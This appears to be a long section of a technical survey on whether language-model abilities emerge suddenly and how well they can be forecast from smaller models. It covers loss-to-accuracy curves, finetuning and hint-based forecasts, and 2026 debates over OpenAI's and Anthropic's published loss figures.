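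The BERT experiment falls in between. Earlier researchers had found grammar-tracking attention heads in finished models, so Chen and colleagues knew what to look for. The heads formed before the model's grammar improved, and when the researchers suppressed them throughout training, that improvement did not happen. Seeing the heads form would therefore be a usable warning, though a short one, because they formed abruptly too. Across 25 BERT models trained with different seeds, the strength of this attention pattern did not predict grammatical accuracy, so it would be little help in forecasting how good a model would become.

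According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nearly all demonstrations that internal changes come before changes in behaviour are retrospective. Researchers analyse a finished model, define a measure and apply that measure to copies saved earlier in training. They could make a forecast instead by fixing the measure on one run and using it to predict the next.

### Training steps and model size

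All these studies of single runs measure change over training time, while the dispute that began in 2022 is mostly about change with model size. A jump over training time need not produce a jump with model size, or the reverse. Suppose every model acquires some ability suddenly, and larger models need less training to do so.

| Parameters | Training tokens before the jump | Ability after 50 billion tokens | After 300 billion | After 1 trillion |
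| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 800 billion | No | No | Yes |
| 1 billion | 400 billion | No | No | Yes |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
| 100 billion | 100 billion | No | Yes | Yes |

If researchers stop every run at 300 billion tokens, the ability seems to emerge between 1 and 10 billion parameters. If they stop at 50 billion or 1 trillion tokens, size makes no difference. Induction heads are a real example of size making little difference by the end of training. Olsson and colleagues' models changed abruptly during training, but the finished models with more than one layer all gained about the same amount from context, whatever their size. A plot of that gain against size would show no emergence beyond the step from one layer to two.

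Conversely, each model might improve gradually throughout its own training, with small models levelling off near chance and large ones continuing to improve. Comparing only the finished models could then show a jump that didn't occur in any single run. Du and colleagues' loss thresholds link training length and model size, since increasing either lowers the loss, but this only works for models trained on the same data.

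Differences in timing might also explain some of the split between seeds. If one run jumps at step 25,000 and another would jump at step 35,000, stopping both at step 30,000 puts them in different groups. The addition models in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained for at most 30,000 steps. By then they had mastered sums of the length they trained on, but that doesn't rule out a later jump, because a network that groks also masters its training data before it generalizes. Training the low-scoring runs for longer would show whether they had failed to learn the general method or only needed more steps.

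## Forecasts of large models from small ones

If an ability improves predictably, researchers should be able to measure it in small models, predict a larger model's score, and then train the larger model to check. Wei asked for this kind of evidence in 2023. Forecasting is hard when the small models still score at chance. A forecast made after scores start rising can save a company money, but it doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen the rise.

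### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI made the best-known forecast while GPT-4 was still in training. It predicted how often the model would solve problems from HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems, using models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute. As Krajewski and colleagues describe it, OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate:

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

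C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. For a single problem, the 2023 formula for exact match implies this curve when compute replaces model size.

If a model never solves a problem, its estimated pass rate is zero, so the logarithm in the formula is minus infinity and so is the average. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts, according to its GPT-4 technical report (2023). It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. The report plots the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

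OpenAI's forecast began after the first successes on each problem. Some of those successes were probably too rare to show up on an ordinary test with one attempt per problem. To that extent, OpenAI was measuring improvement that such a test would miss, as Hu and colleagues later did with PassUntil. But the published forecast doesn't cover the problems that small models couldn't solve at all, which matter most for the dispute about emergence.

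Most people want to know the average pass rate rather than the average logarithm of the pass rate. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, its average pass rate is 45.5%, but the average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 9.5%. A correct forecast of the average logarithm therefore doesn't determine the average pass rate.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

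Most later forecasts have used two steps, the first from compute to loss and the second from loss to accuracy. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, write them as

loss = A/C^α + E

accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(loss − L₀))) + b

The first equation is a power law with a floor E. The second is an S-shaped curve, in which b is the score for guessing, a is the most the score can rise above b, and L₀ is the loss at which the model has made half of that gain. The steepness is set by k, which is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls. The loss can be averaged over a body of text or measured on the correct answers to the task. This procedure is close to the one Wei had proposed.

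The first step, predicting the large model's loss, is the more reliable one, but it takes more care than is often assumed. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted loss curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. The result depended mostly on how thoroughly they had searched for good training settings, such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they couldn't fit a usable law. With 64 the law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are very sensitive to these settings, and a badly tuned one makes the curve bend in the wrong place. They warn that even with good tuning, small errors compound in extrapolation.

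The second step can magnify those errors. For example, suppose a four-option test has b = 0.25, a = 0.75, k = −10 and L₀ = 2.0. If the forecast loss is 1.95 and the real loss is 2.00, the forecast accuracy is 72% and the real accuracy is 62.5%, so a 2.5% error in the loss produces an error of more than nine percentage points in the accuracy.

A worse problem arises when all the small models are at chance, because then there is nothing to fix the position of the S-curve. Here are two curves that differ only in L₀:

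| Loss | Accuracy if L₀ is 2.0 | Accuracy if L₀ is 1.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.6 | 25.2% | 25.0% |
| 2.5 | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| 2.4 | 26.3% | 25.2% |
| 1.9 | 80% | 45% |

On a test of 1,000 questions, luck moves a guessing model's score by about 1.4 points, so nobody could use the first three rows to tell which curve is right. Yet the curves' predictions for the large model differ by 35 points, and knowing that model's exact loss wouldn't help us choose between them.

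One way around this is to estimate the relation between loss and accuracy from other models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecast by Held (2026) for the largest model in the Delphi series. The smaller Delphi models were all at chance on the task, so Held took the relation from models outside the series. That can work if the relation is the same for both sets of models. But it also requires that someone has already trained a model that can do the task, so it can't forecast an ability that no model has yet.

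### How wrong options weaken the link with compute

In their 2024 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues investigated at which step between loss and accuracy a model's score stops following its training compute. They used five families of openly available models, including Pythia and OLMo, and a dozen multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely scores followed compute across a model family, at every stage of the calculation that turns probabilities into accuracy.

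The calculation starts with the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this log-probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Converting it to a probability keeps the models in the same order, so rank correlations don't change. The next step computes the correct option's share of the probability given to all the listed options. With this measure, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Converting the shares into Brier scores made little difference, but converting them into right and wrong answers weakened the correlation again. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

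Most of the damage on ARC-Challenge therefore came at a stage where every quantity is still continuous. The cause is that the share depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. A hypothetical question with four options shows how this works, with each model trained on ten times the compute of the last:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the correct option | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
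| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the other two together | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Log-probability of the correct option | −3.9 | −3.2 | −2.5 | −1.8 |
| Correct option's share | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The log-probability rises in a straight line, so we could forecast the fourth value from the first three. The share moves up and down, and accuracy flips at every step. To forecast either, we would also need to know how the probability of each wrong option changes. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together as models grow, perhaps because a larger model is better at predicting what kind of answer will follow. But for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. They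 suggest fitting a separate trend to every option of every question, but leave open whether such trends would extrapolate.

This result qualifies the one from 2023 by showing that a metric can be smooth without being easy to forecast. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score removed the jumps in the LaMDA experiment, but using the Brier score in the 2024 experiment did little to restore the connection with compute.

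The correlations have two limitations. First, a score that can only be 0 or 1 can correlate only so strongly with compute. If the largest tenth of the models all get a question right and the rest all get it wrong, the correlation with compute rank is just 0.52, even though compute perfectly separates the right answers from the wrong ones. This affects the last stage, from shares to accuracy, but not the earlier drop from 90% to 40%. Second, the correlations are all for single questions. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts among wrong options don't cancel out in an average, because their effect on accuracy isn't linear. That is right in principle, but a benchmark's average can still be much steadier than its individual questions, and other researchers have forecast such averages with some success.

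### How often accuracy follows a simple curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues (2024) to see whether accuracy rose linearly as the exponential of the loss fell. It did on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, accuracy got worse as loss fell, changed direction, varied erratically, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising in an S-curve.

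The 39% is the share of tasks that fit one shape over the range of models in one study, though it is often quoted as the share that people can forecast. An S-curve counts as irregular even if its later part is easy to extrapolate. A task with no trend in that range may show one with larger models.

Their comparison with a second set of experiments makes this clearer. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Gadre's models, which covered a wider range of losses, showed a trend, while the second set showed none. On CommonsenseQA, the trend changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in the other set. Both groups trained models on the same web corpus, but they differed in details such as the architecture, the prompts and, for CommonsenseQA, the number of answer options.

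The relation between loss and accuracy also depends on the text used to measure loss. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web pages, models trained on two different corpora fell on the same curve for HellaSwag, a test of choosing what happens next, but when they used computer code instead, one corpus looked much better than the other. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same switch reversed which corpus looked better. A forecaster therefore has to check the relation again whenever the training data, the text used to measure loss or the task changes.

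### Forecasts that begin after the rise

Krajewski and colleagues took a more optimistic view and dropped the middle step. They fitted accuracy directly to compute:

−log(accuracy) = A/C^α

For multiple-choice tasks, the researchers used accuracy adjusted for guessing. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the curve to training runs that used up to 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and forecast the results of runs that used up to 6.7 times as many. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. The worst forecast, for the grade-school maths questions in GSM8K, was off by 5.6 points. A broken power law with one bend had a slightly larger average error of 2.5 points.

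In a separate comparison, the direct curve had an average error of 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. Krajewski and colleagues blame compounding errors, and write that the two-step curves often fitted the smaller models better but still extrapolated worse. In their own averages, however, the two-step curves also fitted the smaller models worse than the direct curve did, so some of the difference may come from a poor choice of curve for the second step.

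These forecasts are good, but they all begin after scores have risen above chance, because the fit leaves out runs that scored near chance. The researchers also report that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. When they trained a second series of models on web pages alone, the models stayed at chance on the code and maths tasks throughout. The formula could not predict when, or whether, those models would improve.

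Other 2026 work reduces forecast error without much changing the point from which forecasts start. Patel and colleagues used statistics on how well a model predicts the tokens of an expert's solution, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's five most likely. In a single training run, OLMo-3-7B, they related these statistics to accuracy over the first 80,000 steps, then used that relation to predict accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The average error across ten benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute.

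The new method's advantage varied a lot between tasks. On HellaSwag its error was 0.3 points, against 9.4 using loss. On ARC-Easy its error was 4.9 points, against 0.1 using loss. It was the most accurate method on only five of the ten benchmarks. A full forecast made at step 80,000 would also have to predict the statistics. Patel and colleagues tested that separately, on harder reasoning tasks and over about a fourfold increase in compute, and found an average error of 3% of each statistic's range. They haven't shown that the two parts together can forecast accuracy on hard reasoning tasks, where small models tend to score zero. On HellaSwag, by contrast, accuracy was already following a clear trend within the first 80,000 steps.

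*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network trained on the histories of openly available models. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves. But the network uses a model's past accuracy as one of its inputs, and the average doesn't show how well it predicts tasks on which accuracy hasn't yet changed.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) forecast the best score that developers can expect to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They collected thousands of models that people had finetuned or otherwise improved after pretraining, and estimated the score that 98% of the models fall below at each level of compute. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the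 share of newer models below the boundary was within two percentage points of 98%.

The check covered only amounts of compute found in both periods, so it extrapolates over time and not over scale. It doesn't meet Wei's challenge, but it does show that the score attainable at a given scale can change over time, a source of surprise that curves over scale leave out. On the hardest level of a competition maths benchmark, a fit that included release dates put the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model at 3% for the earliest models in the data and 94% for the latest. Part of that gain may come from training the later models on more text, since the comparison holds model size fixed but not compute. Still, a forecast of maths scores from model size alone would have been badly wrong under any metric.

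### Ranking models that still score near zero

Sometimes a developer only needs to know which of two options will be better. In the DataDecide experiments, Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models on 25 different corpora, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and used the small ones to predict which corpus would produce the best 1-billion-parameter model. Ranking the corpora by the scores of 150-million-parameter models got about 80% of pairs right, compared with 50% by chance. None of eight methods that fitted curves across several sizes predicted more accurately for the same compute.

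Some of these predictions did start from models that couldn't do the task. On two sets of programming problems, small models scored so badly that their accuracy was useless for choosing between corpora. When the researchers used the probability of the correct answer instead, they correctly predicted which of two corpora would give the large model higher accuracy for about 80% of pairs. This is direct evidence that real progress can show up in a smooth metric before it shows up in accuracy.

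On two maths benchmarks, the small models' probabilities were almost no use for predicting which corpus would give the highest accuracy at 1 billion parameters, but they did predict which would give the highest probability of the correct answer. So the probabilities had a trend, and the difficulty was in predicting accuracy from them.

The choice of probability also matters, consistent with the 2024 findings of Schaeffer and colleagues. At small scales, the plain probability of the correct answer worked at least as well as any other measure on most tasks. Measures that also counted the wrong options did better only as the small models approached the size of the target model. The plain probability is easier to predict from much smaller models, but it leaves out how the correct answer compares with the wrong options, which decides the score.

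A correct ranking lets us predict which corpus will do better, but not when an ability will appear or how strong it will be. Even the ranking can depend on the metric. van Adrichem and colleagues compared seven models that all scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many disciplines. They ranked the models by average accuracy and by the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.05, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

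### Finetuning as an early signal

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when better models would start to do a task, given only models that score at chance on it. Scoring answers by probability did not remove the jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, so the researchers needed another source of information for their predictions.

They found it in finetuning, which here means further training on examples of the task. A model that scores at chance when prompted may do better than chance after finetuning. With more examples, the improvement starts in weaker models. Snell and colleagues described each curve with a flat stretch and a straight rise:

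accuracy = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

Here B is the score on the flat stretch, A is the slope, and E is the pretraining loss at which accuracy starts to rise. They then fitted a curve for how E changes with the number of finetuning examples D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

Extending this curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without finetuning. Suppose the rise starts at a loss of 2.33 with 8,000 examples, 2.18 with 1,000 and 2.12 with 400. These points lie on a straight line when loss is plotted against the logarithm of the number of examples. Extending the line to six examples predicts that models will start to succeed with a six-example prompt when their loss falls to about 1.83.

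The researchers tested this on OpenLLaMA, an openly available model family with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the curves to copies of the 3-billion-parameter model saved during training and checked the forecasts against the two larger models. The saved copies performed at or very near chance on all four tasks. The forecasts for all four tasks were within 0.1 of the true loss. To see how early they could have made these forecasts, the researchers then removed the best small models from the fit one at a time.

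| Task | Compute at which models first beat chance, relative to the best model in the fit |
| --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

Unlike the GPT-4 forecast, these forecasts meet Wei's challenge, but they extrapolate much less far. Snell and colleagues compare their factor of four with OpenAI's factor of 1,000, which was for abilities that had already begun to improve. Their standard for success is also generous. In the earlier example based on the formula of Du and colleagues, moving the threshold by 0.1 in loss doubled the model size needed. A forecast could therefore pass the test and still be wrong by about as much as the advance warning it was meant to give, although many of the actual errors were much smaller than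 0.1. On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded.

The researchers also applied their method to APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which the three LLaMA 2 models solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of problems. They predicted that models trained in the same way would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check the forecast because the largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion parameters.

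Nobody knows why finetuning has this effect. Snell and colleagues leave open whether it brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up a change that more pretraining would have caused. The explanation may not matter for forecasting as long as the curve keeps its shape between a few hundred examples and the few in a prompt, but the small models provide no data in that range.

Wu and Lo had also fitted their curves to models too small to show the rise, using opposite trends on easy and hard questions, but they chose the curves after seeing the pattern.

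### Forecasts from partial solutions

The longest forecast made from models below the rise dates from November 2026. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave the small models part of the solution instead of training them further. They call the amount of help the hint level, H, and at H = 0 the test is unchanged. In one method, a higher H means that the prompt contains more of a worked solution. In another, it means that fewer of the solution's words are hidden. In a third, a stronger model that is given the solution helps choose each token, and H sets how much it influences the choice.

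They found that accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, and that more help has much the same effect as more compute. Their curve is an S-shape in a weighted sum of the two, with an adjustable floor and ceiling. In its simplest form,

accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₁ × log₁₀(compute) + β₂ × H + β₃

Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to z, and each quarter of the solution also adds 2.

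| Compute | No hint | Half the solution | Three quarters of the solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.03% | 2% | 12% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.25% | 12% | 50% |
| 10²³ | 50% | | |

The scores in the first column are too low to measure on most tests. The other two columns show how much z rises with a tenfold increase in compute and with an extra quarter of the solution. For the model that scores 50% when given three quarters of the solution, removing the hint lowers z by 6, and multiplying the compute by 1,000 raises it by 6. The forecast for the large model without hints is therefore 50%.

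The main test used the Delphi models, which range from 447 million to 25 billion parameters. The largest, trained with 10²³ operations, solved 25.9% of GSM8K problems. Models trained with less than 10²² operations solved between 0.5% and 2%, which is no better than giving the same answer every time. Snell and colleagues report that the most common answer in GSM8K's training questions is right on 2.6% of the test. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the largest model's score to within three points, using the method with a stronger model and only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with up to 10²² operations.

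This forecast spans a factor of 1,000 in compute, the same range as OpenAI's, and it started from models with no visible ability. It is the best answer so far to Wei's challenge, but the researchers made it after the large model existed. They had also seen how accuracy varied with hints across the whole series, including the largest model, before they chose the form of the curve.

The result needed more than one training run per size. The researchers averaged three runs, with different random seeds, at every amount of compute except the largest. Over nine forecasts from different sets of small models, the average error was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 points when they used a single run at each size. Random variation between runs can make a gradual change look like a jump, and it can also make a forecast of that change less accurate.

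The researchers also combined the two methods that need only a worked solution, and tested the combination on Delphi and four other model families. It forecast the largest model's score more accurately than an ordinary S-curve in 17 of 19 cases. The S-curve isn't difficult to beat when the small models all score near zero. For example, an S-curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score almost 100% on AIME, a mathematics competition, but the model scored 12%. The absolute errors are more informative, with a median across all families and benchmarks of 4.3 points for the combined method and 21 for the S-curve.

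The researchers excluded from the main results any task on which every model in a family scored zero, because predicting another zero would be trivial. These tasks still matter to anyone who wants a warning, because a method that always predicts a rise would look good if tested only on tasks where scores rose. Testing it on tasks where larger models kept failing would show how often it gives a false alarm.

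The curve also assumes that help and compute trade off at the same rate even as the help falls to zero. If large models solve a problem by a method that small ones don't have, as Hu and colleagues suggested for some of their tasks, scores with hints might not reveal that method.

All three methods need a correct, readable solution to every problem, and van Adrichem and colleagues expect problems with such solutions to become harder to find as models improve. For long tasks that a model carries out on a computer, they suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish from there. They haven't tried this yet, or applied the method to tests of dangerous abilities.

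## Loss and new abilities in frontier models up to 2026

Laboratories rarely publish the loss of their strongest models, but OpenAI and Anthropic both did in November and December 2026. This let outsiders compare loss, a continuous metric, with the new abilities of the same models.

### OpenAI's loss figures

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which uses the equivalent term "log-perplexity" for loss. He argues that the techniques behind modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. He therefore wants developers to track how well their models predict text and compare the results across companies.

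OpenAI tested 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main loss values. The last column below converts each loss into a typical per-token probability, e^(−loss).

| | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
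| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

GPT-4 and the mathematical model differ in loss by only 0.15, but loss is an average per token, so the differences add up over a text. A typical passage of 100 tokens would be about 3 million (e^15) times as probable under the later model. Practical tasks don't require a model to reproduce OpenAI's code word for word, but the calculation shows how a small change in loss could accompany a large change in performance on long tasks.

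METR, a research organisation that evaluates the most capable models, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The fit leaves out one unreleased internal model. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

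The history of loss looks more like a drop, a plateau and another drop than a single slow trend that sped up in 2026. At the slow trend's rate of 0.022 a year, loss would have fallen by about 0.08 between 2022 and the breakpoint, but it fell by that much from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 came out a year or less after GPT-3.5, so loss was falling at least half as fast then as it did after the breakpoint. It then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The acceleration in 2026 is large compared with this plateau, but much less unusual compared with the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

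### Release dates on the horizontal axis

The plots in the dispute over emergent abilities have scale on the horizontal axis. OpenAI's chart instead uses the date it released or evaluated each model. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) says he would like to see the same plot with training compute on that axis.

A bend in loss plotted against time doesn't imply a bend in loss plotted against scale. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by 0.05. If a company multiplies its compute by 10 over three years and by 100 in the following year, its loss will fall by about 0.017 a year and then by 0.10 a year. A chart by date would show loss falling six times faster, even though the relation between loss and compute had not changed. Such a chart could also hide a real bend in that relation if the company slowed its compute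 growth at the same time.

Better training methods or data could also have caused the acceleration. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could conceivably see "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" as soon as 2027, which suggests that new methods played a large part in 2026. If so, a scaling law fitted to models trained with the older methods would have forecast too high a loss for the new ones, even if loss fell smoothly with scale under each method.

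### The test text and the tokenizer

The tokenizer could also have affected the shape of the curve. OpenAI switched to a new one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens mean a higher loss per token. If the old tokenizer split a passage into 300 tokens and the new one into 290, a model that predicted the passage exactly as well as before would see its loss rise from 0.91 to 0.94. An uncorrected switch could therefore hide some progress and make the plateau after GPT-4 look flatter than it was. It would not explain the fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again that year.

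The other is the test text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, partly because the text is all code and developers have been training recent models on more code. OpenAI concedes that the amount of text is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artifact is possible but unlikely. The small amount is probably the lesser problem, since every model predicts the same text and an unusually hard passage will be hard for all of them. A shift towards code in the training data would be more serious, because it could lower the loss on this text much more than on other text.

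In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 models whose weights anyone can download on three collections of text: web pages, code and a miscellaneous mixture. All the text dated from after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three collections were strongly correlated, and using code instead of web pages made little difference to the results. This makes Ord's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI's models, whose training data may have changed in different ways.

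### Abilities that loss does not register

Pachocki hopes that developers will use loss, together with other measurements, to set "common limits". Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. The proposal depends on loss corresponding at least roughly to ability.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he adds Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable. METR's researchers think Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had no comparable plateau before.

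Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how capable a model will be after pretraining, but he lists three drawbacks of using it as a limit, which the Japanese news site oaoage summarises in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). First, loss barely reflects what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards them for good results. Second, a developer can change the loss by altering the training set-up or the format of the evaluation. Third, a limit on loss would encourage developers to use more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

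Ivanov illustrates the second drawback with an extreme case. A model that never writes the letter Z gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its average loss is infinite, however capable it is otherwise.

For the first drawback, Kaplan compares losses with scores on AECI, an index of general capability:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
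| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason in writing before they answer. The o1 model scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o at the same loss, and o3 beats GPT-4.5 by 12 points although its loss is higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise have almost equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

The same figures contain some evidence that loss tracks ability among models with similar later training. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and the one with the lower loss scores ten points higher, though a single pair can't establish the pattern. Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss had equal scores also came from models that had only been through pretraining.

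Ivanov estimated how much capability rises at a fixed loss. He used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, and fitted

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

to his 19 models, all of them reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Before the fit, he adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The constant c came out at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best openly available models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about half of that pace would have remained if loss had stood still.

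Release date in this formula stands for everything apart from loss that improved over time. That could include better reasoning and also training on benchmark-style questions, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found explained much of newer models' advantage on MMLU. Ivanov also doubts that the figure would apply to the leading companies' models, especially if a limit on loss meant they could improve only in ways other than lowering loss.

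### Accelerations at different times

Improvements in loss and ability did not speed up at the same times, though they should have if the two moved together. Growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, while OpenAI's loss was on its plateau. When the loss began to fall quickly in early 2026, METR saw no matching break in ECI or in its own capability index.

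The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the first acceleration occurred at OpenAI, not across the whole industry. The growth rate of OpenAI's best ECI score roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

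On 5 December, METR's researchers published a possible explanation for the mismatch in a note they describe as less thoroughly reviewed than their reports. As Techkoll summarises it, models differ both in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use additional output tokens. Since both indices let models write as much as they need, scores can rise through better use of long reasoning while loss barely changes. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from better text prediction in some years and from better use of output tokens in others.

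The explanation fits a finding in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. Around the time reasoning models arrived, progress sped up on three of the four measures Epoch examined. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions.

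If METR's researchers are right, scores on tests that forbid written reasoning should improve faster in 2026 than ECI. Pachocki reports something similar in his September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*, writing that better pretraining has made OpenAI's models much smarter even without verbalised reasoning. He gives no scores, so outsiders can't compare that improvement with the fall in loss.

These breaks are all in trends over time, so none is an emergent ability in the 2022 sense. But they weaken the idea that a continuous metric makes progress easy to foresee. Someone who had extrapolated OpenAI's loss from 2023 onwards would have missed the acceleration in ability in 2024. OpenAI took about a year to reduce loss from GPT-5.2's level to 0.76, which would have taken between six and seven years at the earlier rate of 0.022 a year.

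### Matching abilities to values of the loss

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI for more than two decades, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's vertical axis. The criticism is fair as far as the published evidence goes, because Pachocki's post linked groundbreaking mathematics to a loss of about 0.76 only after a model had produced that mathematics. Outsiders could hardly have made the prediction, since OpenAI had kept both the test text and the losses private. OpenAI's researchers could have, and a dated internal forecast would be good evidence against Yudkowsky's remark. Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company.

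Even in hindsight, loss and ability match only loosely. A single model with the ability at a loss of 0.76 doesn't show that the ability begins there, because it could have begun anywhere between that value and the loss of the last model that lacked it. The same pretrained model might also have failed with less reinforcement learning, just as GPT-4o falls far short of o1. And if capability keeps rising at a fixed loss, as Ivanov found for open models, later developers may reach the same mathematical ability at a higher loss, so a threshold read off the chart in 2026 would soon be out of date.

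It's also unclear how sharp the change in mathematical ability was. Success on open problems is usually measured as strictly as exact match, so a proof with one missing step counts as a failure. Schaeffer and colleagues would expect gradual improvement to look like a jump under such a measure. Their remedy is hard to apply in advance, because nobody can calculate the log-probability of a correct proof that doesn't exist yet. Once the proofs exist, researchers could measure how probable they are under older models that weren't trained on them. A steady rise from GPT-4 onwards would suggest that the ability had been developing gradually. OpenAI's average loss on code can't show whether this happened, because an average can fall smoothly while individual skills appear suddenly.

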